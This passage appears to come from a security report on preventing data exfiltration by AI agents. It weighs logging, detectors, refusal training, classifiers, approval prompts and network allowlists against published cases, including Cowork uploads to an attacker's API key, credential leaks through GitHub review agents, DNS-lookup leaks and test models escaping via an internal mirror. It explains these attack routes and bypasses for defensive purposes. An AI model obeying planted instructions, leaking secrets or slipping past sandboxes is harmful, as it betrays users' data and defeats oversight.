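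Many refused connections are harmless, and a leak through a permitted host never appears among the refusals. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to prevent AI agents from exfiltrating data* (2026) therefore goes too far in calling the refusals "a complete record of exfiltration attempts". NVIDIA's *Accessing Logs* shows that OpenShell also logs the connections it allows, along with the rule that permitted each one. An investigator looking for data that got out needs those entries more than the refusals.

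Single log entries often mean little until someone reads them in order. Suppose the agent that maintains the online shop installs a new library. A minute later, a script from that library tries to contact an unfamiliar server, and the proxy blocks the request. The same script then sends an unusually large request to the code host, which the proxy allows. The installation and the upload would each look normal alone, and the blocked request might have been a usage report. Together, the three events are a good reason to stop the agent and find out what the script sent.

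Software can look for such sequences automatically. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how to find agents that employees run without permission, discusses Sysmon, a Windows monitoring tool that records when programs start and which connections they open. Administrators can also set Sysmon to record which program looked up each domain name. One rule built on these records would raise an alert when a program looks up the address of a language-model service and then starts a command shell. The rule runs continuously, so it can catch an agent that starts and finishes between periodic scans.

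*Detecting Shadow AI* states that monitoring on the user's computer does not cover agents running in virtual machines, containers or the cloud. This matters for the controls in the earlier sections, because moving an agent into a sandbox limits what it can leak but may also hide its activity from the company's existing tools. The sandbox and its proxy then have to keep their own records, as OpenShell does, and send them somewhere the agent cannot alter them.

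Investigators also benefit from knowing which task led to a connection. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the core of an operating system, to read the agent's exchanges with its model and record the accompanying system actions. An investigator can then compare those exchanges with what the computer did. If the user asked for a summary of a manual and the agent then opened a cloud login file, the investigator can see the mismatch even if the connection's destination looks harmless.

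Delayed actions are harder to trace. If an agent saves a script and the computer's scheduler runs it the next morning, the chain of parent processes leads to the scheduler, not the agent. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by labeling each exchange with the model and passing the label on to the processes, files and network connections that result. The saved script keeps its label, so a connection it opens the next day can still be traced to the original exchange. The system slowed the computer by less than 8% on average. The case studies show that the tracing works, but the system does not decide which connections are hostile.

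A log of full prompts and decrypted requests will eventually contain passwords and private messages, so it needs at least as much protection as the data it came from. Masking known secrets before storing an entry reduces the risk of exposing them, and deleting entries after a short time limits how much a thief could steal.

### Detection rates and false alarms

No published study appears to give both detection and false-alarm rates for data leaks in the network traffic of agents doing real work. The closest evidence comes from laboratory traffic or from records of agents' tool calls.

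Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded the network traffic from 3,114 runs of agents on ordinary and malicious tasks. They then tested 13 existing detectors on 209 of those runs, of which 20 were malicious. The detectors used the direction, size and timing of messages, but not their contents or addresses. All 13 were right more than 90% of the time, but a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 189 of the 209 runs, or 90.4%. One detector, AWF, had exactly this accuracy and caught only three of the malicious runs. Seven of the 13 detectors caught fewer than half of the malicious runs.

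Some did much better, such as Deep Fingerprinting, which caught 17 of the 20 malicious runs and wrongly flagged two of the 189 ordinary ones. But success depended a lot on the task. Four detectors caught nearly all the attacks on websites, which involve a lot of unusual traffic, but none of the runs in which the agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape a sandbox. Li and colleagues explain that the traffic from these last two tasks looks much like that of ordinary programming when its contents are encrypted.

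None of the malicious tasks was an injected data leak, so the results don't measure how well the detectors would find one. A leak in a single small request would probably be closer to the hard cases than to the easy ones. But a company monitoring its own network would know each connection's destination, which Li and colleagues deliberately hid from the detectors.

Even a detector that does well in such a test can overwhelm its users with false alarms, because most sessions are harmless. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations in which attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, then calculated how detectors would perform if only 2% of sessions were attacks. The paper's detectors read records of tool calls, but the same arithmetic applies to network traffic.

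One of the detectors tested catches 77% of hijacked sessions and also flags 19.2% of harmless ones. If 20 of 1,000 sessions were hijacked, it would flag about 15 of them, along with about 188 of the harmless ones. An analyst would receive about 203 alerts, of which about 8% would be real. The same detector scores 0.879 on the usual summary measure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the harmless sessions in the test were built to look suspicious. With only plainly benign ones, about 12% of the alerts would be real.

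The detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on one set of agent records also did no better than chance on another. AlignmentCheck, a monitor in which a language model compares each action with the user's request, transferred well, scoring 0.93 on the second set. But at an attack rate of 2%, about nine in ten of its alerts there would still be false. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reports that an earlier detector did worse on harmless data, wrongly flagging 66.7% of it.

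The evidence closest to a field result comes from Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code. According to figures Anthropic published in March, reported in gu-log (2026), the full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. The false-alarm rate is low, but an agent that makes 250 calls a day would still have about one wrongly blocked. In later tests with synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions, improvements cut the miss rate from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that this is not the miss rate on real traffic.

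The classifier reviews an action before it happens, so it can prevent a leak that a search of the logs would only find afterward. But like any check on commands, it does not cover what a script sends once it is running. A network monitor might catch such a request, but there is no comparable figure for how often it would do so.

A company that wants such figures for its own agents has to measure them itself. It can run a detector for a few weeks without blocking anything and have someone check how many of the alerts were false. To estimate how many leaks the detector misses, the company can plant canaries and send them to a server it owns, both through unfamiliar hosts and through the services its agents use every day.

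## The case for models and users that refuse

By the time a test server receives a canary, the agent has already read the hostile text, opened the file and sent the request. A model that recognises the planted instruction and ignores it stops the leak before opening the file, so the owner doesn't have to revoke a key and no analyst has to pick one real alert out of a dozen false ones.

Refusal also works where network destinations have to stay open, as they do for research and answering mail. A legitimate action and a theft may then send the same data to the same server, and differ only in whether the user wanted it sent. A model that has read the user's request is in a good position to judge that, while a host list only restricts where data can go. When refusal works, the agent skips the planted paragraph and finishes the task, and the user doesn't have to maintain a list or deal with a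 failed installation.

ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes a strong version of this claim from Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic. Writing about Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, he said that combining a well-aligned model, probes that detect injections and Claude Code's action classifier reduces the success rate of injection attacks to "~0".

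### Training and standing rules

Companies train a model to resist injections by giving it an ordinary task with a hostile instruction somewhere in the material, then rewarding it for finishing the task and penalising it for following the instruction. How well this works depends heavily on the quality and variety of the attacks, which people write slowly.

OpenAI built GPT-Red, a model that writes attacks, and trained it through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI compared it with human testers on scenarios that differed from its training, using the older GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a successful indirect injection in 84% of the scenarios, while human testers did so in 13%. These attacks give OpenAI plenty of training material, but the gap also means that a model can withstand human testers and still be easy for an automated attacker to compromise.

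A developer can also write rules into the system prompt, the standing text a model receives before the user's request. A confidentiality rule might forbid the agent to send file contents outside the company, or require it to ask before making any network request. Microsoft combines a hardened system prompt with "spotlighting", which marks off untrusted text from the rest of the input, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Such rules are easy to write, take effect at once and can be tailored to the data a company wants to protect. But the model receives them as text, just as it receives the injection, and nothing outside the model enforces them.

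### A second model as a check

A classifier is a separate model that labels text or actions as acceptable or suspicious. An input classifier checks what a tool returns before the agent's own model reads it. Anthropic routes tool calls in Claude Code and Claude Cowork through proxies that can run this check, and notes that the classifier can be small and fast because it does not have to do the agent's reasoning. Anthropic accepts the extra delay because, after a leak, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

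Other classifiers review the actions an agent proposes. Claude Code's auto mode works this way, and Anthropic reports that it catches about 83% of "overeager" behaviours, which go beyond what the user asked for, before they happen. These behaviours can occur with or without an attacker, so the figure is not a detection rate for injections.

An action classifier can catch an upload that has nothing to do with the task even if the input classifier missed the instruction behind it. If each check missed 10% of attacks and their mistakes were unrelated, only 1% would pass both. The mistakes are probably related, since text that gets past one language model may well get past another. Neither check helps much when the instruction comes from the user, as it did in Anthropic's phishing exercise.

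### Injection results in the system cards

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, states that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), calls it "more resistant than Opus 5", omitting that the two models may have performed about equally on some tests.

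Opus 5 already resisted prompt injection well. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, according to the model's own card, no attacks on browser agents succeeded across 129 scenarios. In a more general test by Gray Swan, a security firm, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

Zero failures in 129 scenarios is impressive, but the model could still fail in real attacks. If the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a model with a true failure rate of 2.3% would pass all of them about one time in twenty. They are not a random sample, because they include only attacks that someone thought of. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

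In figures updated on 3 August, OpenAI reports GPT-5.6 Sol's results on indirect injections separately from those on direct attacks, in which the user tries to override instructions that should take priority. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and an average of 3.77% of the indirect ones. TechRepublic notes that these are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

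These results don't show whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's model is safer. The 2.0% rate allows 15 attempts, while the 3.77% is a share of individual attacks, and the attackers and tasks also differed. Neither rate should be assumed to apply to the companies' newer models. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November.

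Results can differ just as widely for a single model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without added safeguards. When it operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Opus 4.6 is now an old model, but the spread is a good reason to ask for a rate measured in the setting where the agent will work.

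### What a hundred attempts do to a low rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With 300 attempts, that chance rises to about 95%.

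Real attempts don't follow the formula closely. Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, with strong attacks and different numbers of attempts. The table compares the test results, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, with the formula's values for the same single-attempt rate.

| Attempts | If attempts were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
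| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

(The last figure is also 63% by coincidence.) The measured rate falls well below the formula because attempts against the same target are correlated. An attack that has failed will often fail again in a similar form, and some tasks give an attacker few opportunities. In the extreme case, attacks would always succeed on one task in 100 and never on the other 99. The average success rate would be 1% per attempt, but 100 attempts against a randomly chosen task would still have only a 1% chance of producing any success.

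Adaptation may push the rate up instead, because an attacker who sees how the agent responds can revise the next attempt. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a Gray Swan test succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on single attempts and about 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive ones. The formula gives 9.5% for a single-attempt rate of exactly 0.1%, but only 4.9% for 0.05%. Because the reported single-attempt rate is rounded, this result doesn't show which effect was larger.

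For a company with many agents, the expected number of successful injections is more useful than the chance of at least one, and calculating it does not require assuming that attacks succeed independently of each other. If the company's agents read 10,000 hostile pages in a year and 1% of the injections succeed, it should expect 100 successes. These may well come in clusters, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, and an attack that works on one agent can work on the rest within hours.

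### The user's request changes the risk

*Beyond the Payload* kept the attacks fixed and varied what the user asked for, whereas system-card tests mostly vary the attack. The experimenters planted malicious code in 20 real software projects and gave the projects to Codex, running GPT-5.4. They combined four tasks, four ways of phrasing the request and three sets of standing rules, for 1,920 runs in all.

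The mock server counted leaks, and a language model read the record of each run and noted whether the agent had called the planted content suspicious, warned the user or refused. A run can include both a leak and a warning, because an agent may warn the user about code it has already run.

| Task | Runs in which the secret reached the server |
|---|---|
| Run the project's tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
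| Add a requested feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% |

Running the tests was about five times as risky as fixing a bug. An agent fixing a bug reads and changes selected files and may never run the poisoned one, whereas an agent asked to run the tests normally runs it and seems to treat test files as tooling that doesn't need checking. The agent also gave fewer warnings when running tests than during installation, even though testing was the riskiest task. Testing also had the highest leak rate and the fewest warnings with GPT-5.5, with OpenCode (another coding agent) and with Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, though the overall level of leaks varied a lot.

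In these runs, the planted code itself sent the data, so the model had to recognise the code as malicious before running it. Training a model to ignore instructions in documents doesn't necessarily teach it to recognise malicious code.

The phrasing of requests mattered less. Very short, vague requests cut the odds of a leak by about 29% compared with the standard wording, though this result was barely statistically significant. *Beyond the Payload* offers two conflicting explanations. Agents with vague instructions may do less and so never reach the malicious code, or they may explore more and discover it. Until we know which is right, it would be unwise to write vague requests as a precaution. Requests full of typing errors had no reliable effect.

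Security rules in the system prompt did not reliably lower the leak rate. Some runs included explicit rules, such as not running unverified code or asking before making network requests. The agents in these runs warned users more often, but the warning often came after the code had run, too late to prevent the leak. A late warning still helps if the secret was a password, because the owner can change it.

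### Instructions inside an error message

Coding agents spend much of their time reading error messages and acting on them. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when someone else controls the program that produces those messages. In a typical case, one team's agent is building a website that depends on another team's server. The server's owner is entitled to report that a request failed and why, but has no right to change files or use credentials on the first team's machine. An attacker who takes over the server can use its error messages to ask the agent to do either.

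The experiment tested ten attacks across four programming languages and five models, all using the same research software. The attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials, or 94.8%. That figure includes attacks that wasted computing resources or tampered with the project, so it doesn't measure leaks alone. The attacks succeeded in 61.3% of trials on Codex and 58.7% on Claude Code, both commercial coding agents. Both products blocked many of the more openly dangerous requests, but their resistance depended strongly on how the request was worded.

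A smaller experiment isolated the effect of where the text appears. Fu and colleagues put an identical hostile message in an ordinary project file, in a log, or in the error returned by the agent's own last action:

| Model | Project file | Log | Error message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.9% | 35.6% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.2% | 57.8% | 97.8% |

Both models are modest by late 2026 standards, and newer ones may do better. The pattern is still a warning about injection tests, because someone who tested only the project file would have concluded that Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. It also fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge a passage's role by how it sounds, since an error message normally does tell the agent what to fix next.

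Fu and colleagues also tried adding defences to the prompt. A general security warning stopped few attacks. Explicit rules about particular operations stopped far more, but also made the agents refuse many legitimate requests. The trial was preliminary, but it suggests that refusal can inconvenience users. A developer whose agent will not change a file permission has to change it by hand or relax the rule. A network allowlist creates a similar problem when it omits a package server the developer needs. Fu and colleagues suggest that software should track which component a message came from and check sensitive actions against what that component's owner is allowed to do, but they did not build or test such a system.

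### Asking the user

With an approval prompt, the agent shows the user an action before taking it and waits for a yes or no. The user knows the purpose of the task better than any classifier and can refuse a request that looks wrong, even if the model has already accepted it.

Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's usage data. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so this rate alone does not prove that users were careless. But Anthropic also found that people paid less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grew. This effect, known as approval fatigue, appeared within weeks of the product's launch.

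Experienced users let the agent proceed without asking for approval about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often while it works. This approach is sensible for catching an agent that drifts off course over several minutes, but it works poorly for leaks because a leak can be over in one request.

The user also has to understand the permission prompt. Anthropic could assume that most Claude Code users can read a shell command, but not that office workers using Cowork can, so it gave Cowork a fixed boundary instead. Even an expert can't refuse something that happens before the prompt appears. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code in a downloaded project run before the user could say whether they trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait to read a project's settings until the user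 accepts the trust prompt.

Asking less often helps with fatigue. Anthropic saw 84% fewer prompts after adding a sandbox. At that rate, a developer who used to answer 100 prompts a day would answer 16, mostly about actions that cross the sandbox's boundary, where a careful answer does the most good.

NVIDIA's AI Red Team objects to saving a user's approvals to avoid asking the same question again. In its example, a user allows one legitimate change to a start-up file outside the project, and an attacker later uses the same permission to plant code there.

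The same reasoning applies to network connections. Suppose a developer lets the agent contact a charting library's website to download an example. The developer has agreed to a download, but a saved approval records only the host. If the agent later follows instructions on a hostile page to upload the project's settings to that site, the saved approval covers the upload too, and the developer isn't asked.

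Asking the user every time would bring back the fatigue, which NVIDIA's team also warns about. The team's approach reduces the number of questions by settling most cases in advance. It uses fixed lists of what is blocked and permitted, and lets the agent freely change ordinary files inside the project. The user decides only on the remaining actions, one at a time. A tired or deceived user can still approve a bad connection, but the approval applies only to that connection, not to every later one to the same host.

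## Does an allowlist hold when allowed services accept anyone's data?

Most network allowlists record only the host, so they have the same gap as a saved approval. An environment might be allowed to reach only a code host, a package server and the model's provider, but critics argue that many of these services store data for anyone who opens an account, including an attacker. People who rely on allowlists treat such approved hosts as safe destinations and expect the restriction to keep stolen data from reaching an attacker.

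A hostname identifies the organisation that runs the server, but not the customer whose account will receive the data, which is what matters in a theft. The online shop's sample policy could distinguish between projects only because its proxy decrypted traffic.

The disagreement therefore depends on how many approved services accept data on a stranger's behalf, and on whether a control at the edge of the environment can distinguish the stranger's account from the user's. Published cases from 2025 and 2026 show that popular services do accept such data. Whether a control can distinguish the accounts varies by service.

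### Claude Cowork and a stranger's account

The best-documented case involves Claude's chat service. In 2025 Anthropic let the sandbox where Claude runs code make network requests, by default only to a short list of hosts. The setting was called "Package managers only", but the first host on the list was Anthropic's own API, which other programs use to access Claude. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how Johann Rehberger exploited that entry in October. Anyone can open an account with the API and upload files to it. A hostile document could get Claude to save the user's latest conversation as a file and upload it to an account that Rehberger controlled. According to Anthropic's documentation, each upload could be up to 30 MB.

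The attack worked on the first try, but for a long time afterwards Claude refused the planted instructions, and Rehberger had to rework them before the demonstration became reliable. The allowlist did not stop any of the attempts.

Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, saying it concerned model safety. Five days later the company said that leaks of this kind were in scope and that it should not have closed the report. Rehberger had suggested making the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

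Anthropic had not made that change when it released Claude Cowork as a research preview in January 2026. By default, Cowork allowed web traffic only to listed hosts, which Willison's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026) describes as protection against injections that steal data. Anthropic's API was on this list too. Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that Cowork had the same weakness.

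In the demonstration, a user connected Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents. The user also uploaded a file from the internet that was disguised as a skill for real estate work and contained hidden instructions, then asked Cowork to analyse the folder. Without asking for approval, Cowork uploaded a loan estimate containing financial figures and parts of social security numbers to the attacker's Anthropic account. The attacker could then ask Claude questions about the document.

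PromptArmor ran this version on Claude Haiku, a small model. In a separate test, the more resistant Claude Opus 4.5 leaked customer records in the same way after reading a malicious integration guide. PromptArmor gives no success rate for either model.

Anthropic writes of this attack, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." Cowork can't work without calling Anthropic's API, so the API's host had to be on the allowlist. The proxy found the host on the list and forwarded the upload. But the request contained the attacker's API key, and the key determines which account the service uses, so the data went to the attacker's account.

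Cowork already kept the user's credentials out of the sandbox, but that didn't prevent the attack either, because the attacker had supplied a working key along with the instructions.

When Anthropic released Cowork, it advised users to avoid giving it access to sensitive files and to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor objected that Anthropic was also encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops, and that most of them could not be expected to recognise a prompt injection. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reports that within days Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating Cowork's virtual machine.

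Anthropic explained the repair in May. A proxy inside the virtual machine now intercepts all traffic to Anthropic's API and forwards a request only if it carries the session token that the machine received, so it refuses any other key, even a valid one. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something for the sender, since data could leave that way too.

The check has to happen on the user's side, in the virtual machine, because that is the only place where a request can be identified as coming from inside Cowork. On Anthropic's servers, the request looks like one from any other program, and an upload with the attacker's key looks like a customer storing a file.

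Running the proxy inside the virtual machine also has a drawback, because the code it restricts runs there too. Anthropic notes that two of Cowork's isolation mechanisms sit outside the virtual machine's operating system and would keep working even if an agent took full control inside the machine. A proxy inside the machine presumably wouldn't survive that, but it still stops the attack that PromptArmor demonstrated, which didn't involve taking control of the machine.

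Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant". Allowing a host gives the agent, and anyone who hijacks it, every function that the host offers. In Cowork, permission to call the model had also allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account. On this view, anyone adding a host should check what an attacker could do with it, as well as whether its owner is reputable.

The fix was possible because Anthropic issues the session tokens, runs the service and builds the virtual machine. A company that uses someone else's code host or storage service controls only its own end of the connection, so it can build a similar proxy only if it can tell from a request which account will receive the data.

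### Other services on common allowlists

PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) reviews hosts that companies often approve for their agents. It calls the allowlist the primary defence against an agent tricked into sending data out, then explains how several popular entries weaken it.

| Type of service | Why operators allow it | What makes it risky |
|---|---|---|
| Public package registry, such as npm | Agents install packages to build and test software | Anyone with a free account can publish a package, so an agent could publish private data where the attacker can read it |
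| Code host, such as GitHub | Agents download projects and single files | An agent could upload data to a public page; an attacker's own pages can also supply it with further instructions |
| Online documents, such as Google Docs | Agents need the company's own documents | The same host serves forms that anyone can create, and a form's owner receives whatever the agent submits |
| Cloud storage and servers at Amazon or Microsoft, allowed with a wildcard | A developer needs one storage area or one machine | Any customer can rent storage or a machine that the same wildcard covers |

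The review bases its conclusions on what each service lets its customers do and reports no tests, so it does not show how often an attacker would succeed. PromptArmor also sells monitoring of AI products, so it has an interest in finding such risks. But readers can easily check that accounts with these services are quick to open and normally let customers receive data from other people, which are the main facts behind the review.

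PromptArmor suggests asking four things about a host before approving it:

- Can customers get their own addresses there and see who visits them?
- Does it accept data from anyone with a valid key, including a key that an attacker has planted?
- Can a visitor submit content to a place that a stranger controls?
- Does someone untrustworthy own the domain?

Most coding agents need a large code host, and a large code host does badly on the second and third questions. A company that rejected every host with a bad answer would have very little left on its allowlist. The questions are more useful for deciding which entries need further restriction and for removing entries the work doesn't require.

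An allowlist makes exfiltration harder even when some allowed services accept anyone's data. Instead of sending the data to any server, the attacker has to find a function on an allowed service that accepts it and, in many cases, hold an account that the service can trace and close. The list also blocks code written to contact a server that isn't on it, such as Tenet's package.

### Credentials that left through GitHub

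Binding requests to an account would not have stopped a set of leaks that Aonan Guan reported in April 2026. They involved GitHub Actions, a service that runs programs automatically in response to events in a project, such as a proposed change. Many projects use it to run agents that review changes or answer bug reports. These agents read text from outsiders and often run on a machine that holds the project's keys.

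Guan (2026), in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, reports hijacking three of them, two with help from researchers at Johns Hopkins University. The first was Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks proposed changes for vulnerabilities. A hostile title on a proposed change led it to run commands and include the output in its report as a security finding. The workflow then posted the report, which contained an Anthropic API key and a GitHub token, as a comment on the proposed change. The output also went into the workflow's log, where few maintainers would have looked. Google's Gemini CLI Action posted its own API key as a public comment.

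GitHub's Copilot agent was the hardest target because GitHub had added three controls outside the model. A filter removed sensitive variables from the agent's shell, but the agent could still read them from other programs on the same machine. A scanner checked the agent's work for credentials in known formats, but missed these because the agent had saved them in a different form. A firewall limited the agent to approved hosts, which had to include GitHub. The agent submitted a file containing four credentials as part of its proposed change, where an outsider could download it.

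These attacks needed no server outside GitHub, so a monitor that flags unfamiliar destinations would not have caught them. Guan calls them "Comment and Control", a play on command and control, because the attacker sends instructions and collects the results on the same site.

Copilot is the only one of the three agents for which Guan describes a network allowlist, so only its case tests one directly. An allowlist would have made little difference for the other two, because it would have had to allow GitHub, where they post their work.

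Not every project with such an agent was exposed. By default, GitHub withholds a project's secrets from workflows that start when an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of the project. Some projects override that default, and Guan's attack on Gemini used issues and comments rather than a proposed change. The Anthropic and Google agents could start without action by a maintainer, while Copilot started only after a maintainer assigned it the issue. The maintainer would have seen a harmless request, because GitHub's normal view did not display the planted instructions.

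All three vendors confirmed the findings and paid for them, but their remedies were narrow:

| Vendor | Payment | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | Rated the flaw critical (9.4 out of 10), blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation |
| Google | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the system prompt |
| GitHub | $500 | Called the flaw a known "architectural limitation" and said it was exploring further restrictions |

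GitHub had closed the report, saying it could not reproduce the problem, but reopened it after Guan sent evidence from Copilot's own code. Guan told SecurityWeek (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*) that Google's change left the agent with the same tools as before. He also said the attack on Anthropic's agent still worked in principle, though he had not attempted a complete attack after the fix.

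Anthropic's documentation warning may protect users better than its code change. In the documentation, Anthropic states that the tool is not hardened against prompt injection and should review only trusted proposals, and it recommends that a maintainer approve each outside contributor's workflow before it runs (Lyons, 2026, *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*). Following this advice removes the untrusted text, one of the three conditions for a leak. It also makes the tool much less convenient for open-source projects, where strangers' proposals most need checking.

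None of the vendors published an advisory or requested a CVE, the public identifier that security teams use to track a flaw. Guan told Lyons that he knew of users who had locked their set-up to a vulnerable version and might never learn of the flaw. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, automated scanners also depend on CVEs, so they would not warn those users either.

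*Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that in August the security firm Novee presented critical flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and showed how a single untrusted GitHub issue could compromise an automated workflow.

### Name lookups in 2025

Two older cases involved DNS lookups, which can carry data out and are not covered by an allowlist of web hosts. In 2025, Rehberger found that two coding agents would make these lookups without asking the user.

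Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes a data leak through commands that Claude Code ran without approval. Claude Code normally asked before running a command, but not if the command was on a list of those deemed harmless. Some of the listed commands made DNS lookups, and hostile text in a source file could get Claude Code to use them to leak a key from the developer's machine. Rehberger reported the flaw on 26 May 2025. Anthropic rated it as high severity and fixed it by 6 June, in version 1.0.4, with a public CVE.

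Amazon Q Developer, an extension with more than a million downloads, had the same weakness. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* dates the report of the flaw to 5 July 2025. Amazon fixed it without publishing an advisory or a CVE, and Rehberger could not tell which version introduced the fix. For both products, he had recommended taking the lookup commands off the list so that the user would have to approve them.

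Both vulnerabilities have been fixed. The allowlists that failed covered commands, not hosts, but a host allowlist has the same gap if the operator leaves DNS lookups open.

### Four replies to the critics

Defenders can tighten an allowlist entry without removing it by tying requests to the user's own account, naming exact hosts instead of wildcards, allowing only reads, or replacing a public service with a private mirror. The table applies each of these measures to four of the published leaks. The verdicts are inferred from how the leaks worked, and nobody has reported testing them.

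| Restriction | Cowork upload | Copilot's proposed change | Review posted as a comment | Reads from Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account-bound token | Stops it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Exact host | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Read-only access | Stops it, but also stops Cowork | Stops it, but the agent can't submit work | Stops the comment but not the log | No effect |
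| Private mirror | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops it if the mirror replaces the public site |

**Account-bound tokens** have the best record, because Anthropic adopted one in response to a real attack. If Anthropic had followed Rehberger's suggestion in October, PromptArmor's demonstration in January would very probably have failed. The method works only if the user's account is private. Copilot, for example, used the project's own access to write to the right project, and the attacker read the result there like any other visitor.

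*Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes a different limit. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork agent could email the user's own inbox without approval, and its messages could include images from outside sites. When the user opened such a message, loading the images could send data to an attacker. The agent had written only to its own user, and the leak happened in the program that displayed the message.

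**Allowing only exact hosts** would not have prevented any of the four cases, because the approvals already named a specific host or covered a service the agent had to use. It would address the cloud storage wildcards in the last row of PromptArmor's review. The precaution is easy and still worthwhile, but it helps only where each customer has a separate host name, and GitHub and Anthropic's API serve all their customers from shared ones.

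Read-only access to an allowed service can still leak data, as a flaw published in June 2026 shows. Claude Code's web-fetching tool had approved all of Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models and data. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), the tool would therefore read from a stranger's repository without asking the user, even if the user had restricted the agent's tools. Those reads left a record on the site, and that record could carry data out even though the agent uploaded nothing. GitLab lists the flaw as medium severity, and Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.163.

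A leak of this kind probably moves far less data than a file upload, but a password is short enough to leak this way. Approving only the repositories that a project uses would have prevented the leak, because the attacker's repository would not have been on the list.

An agent that has to write can't do its job with read-only access. Read-only access is more feasible in the Security Review case, because a review could reach the maintainers without a public comment. But the output would still have been in the workflow's log, so a project that removes the right to comment also has to restrict access to the log.

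**Private mirrors** address the registry row of the review. If the agent can reach only the company's own package server, and can't publish there, an attacker's npm account is useless. A mirror doesn't help with a model's API or a code host, because the agent needs the live service. An internal mirror can also be a way out. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models under test had reached the open internet, and then Hugging Face's systems, through an internal package server that was the only service their environment permitted. A company should therefore maintain and monitor its mirror as part of its security barrier.

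The Copilot leak is the hardest case for allowlists because the host, account and action were all legitimate, and only the file's contents were wrong. Restrictions on the destination can't distinguish that submission from a legitimate one. Keeping the four credentials off the agent's machine would have left no credentials to send. Guan similarly advises giving an agent only the tools and secrets its job requires, so that one that summarises issues can't write to the project. That advice protects credentials better than it protects code, as the GitLost leak from private repositories showed.

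### Testing a policy against attackers who adapt

The published cases prove that there were particular ways to get data out, but they don't show how often an attacker would get past a well-made policy. Each researcher looked for a hole and wrote about it after finding one, so the policies that held went unreported. Companies that sell agents publish attack success rates for their models, sometimes after 100 attempts. The same kind of figure for a network policy would do more to settle the disagreement than another demonstration.

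Such a test would have to use policies that people run. Three candidates are a vendor's default list, a short list for a single project, such as the 12 hosts that INNOQ's developer needed, and that same short list with account-bound tokens wherever a service supports them. The agents would do ordinary work under each policy, with canaries among their files.

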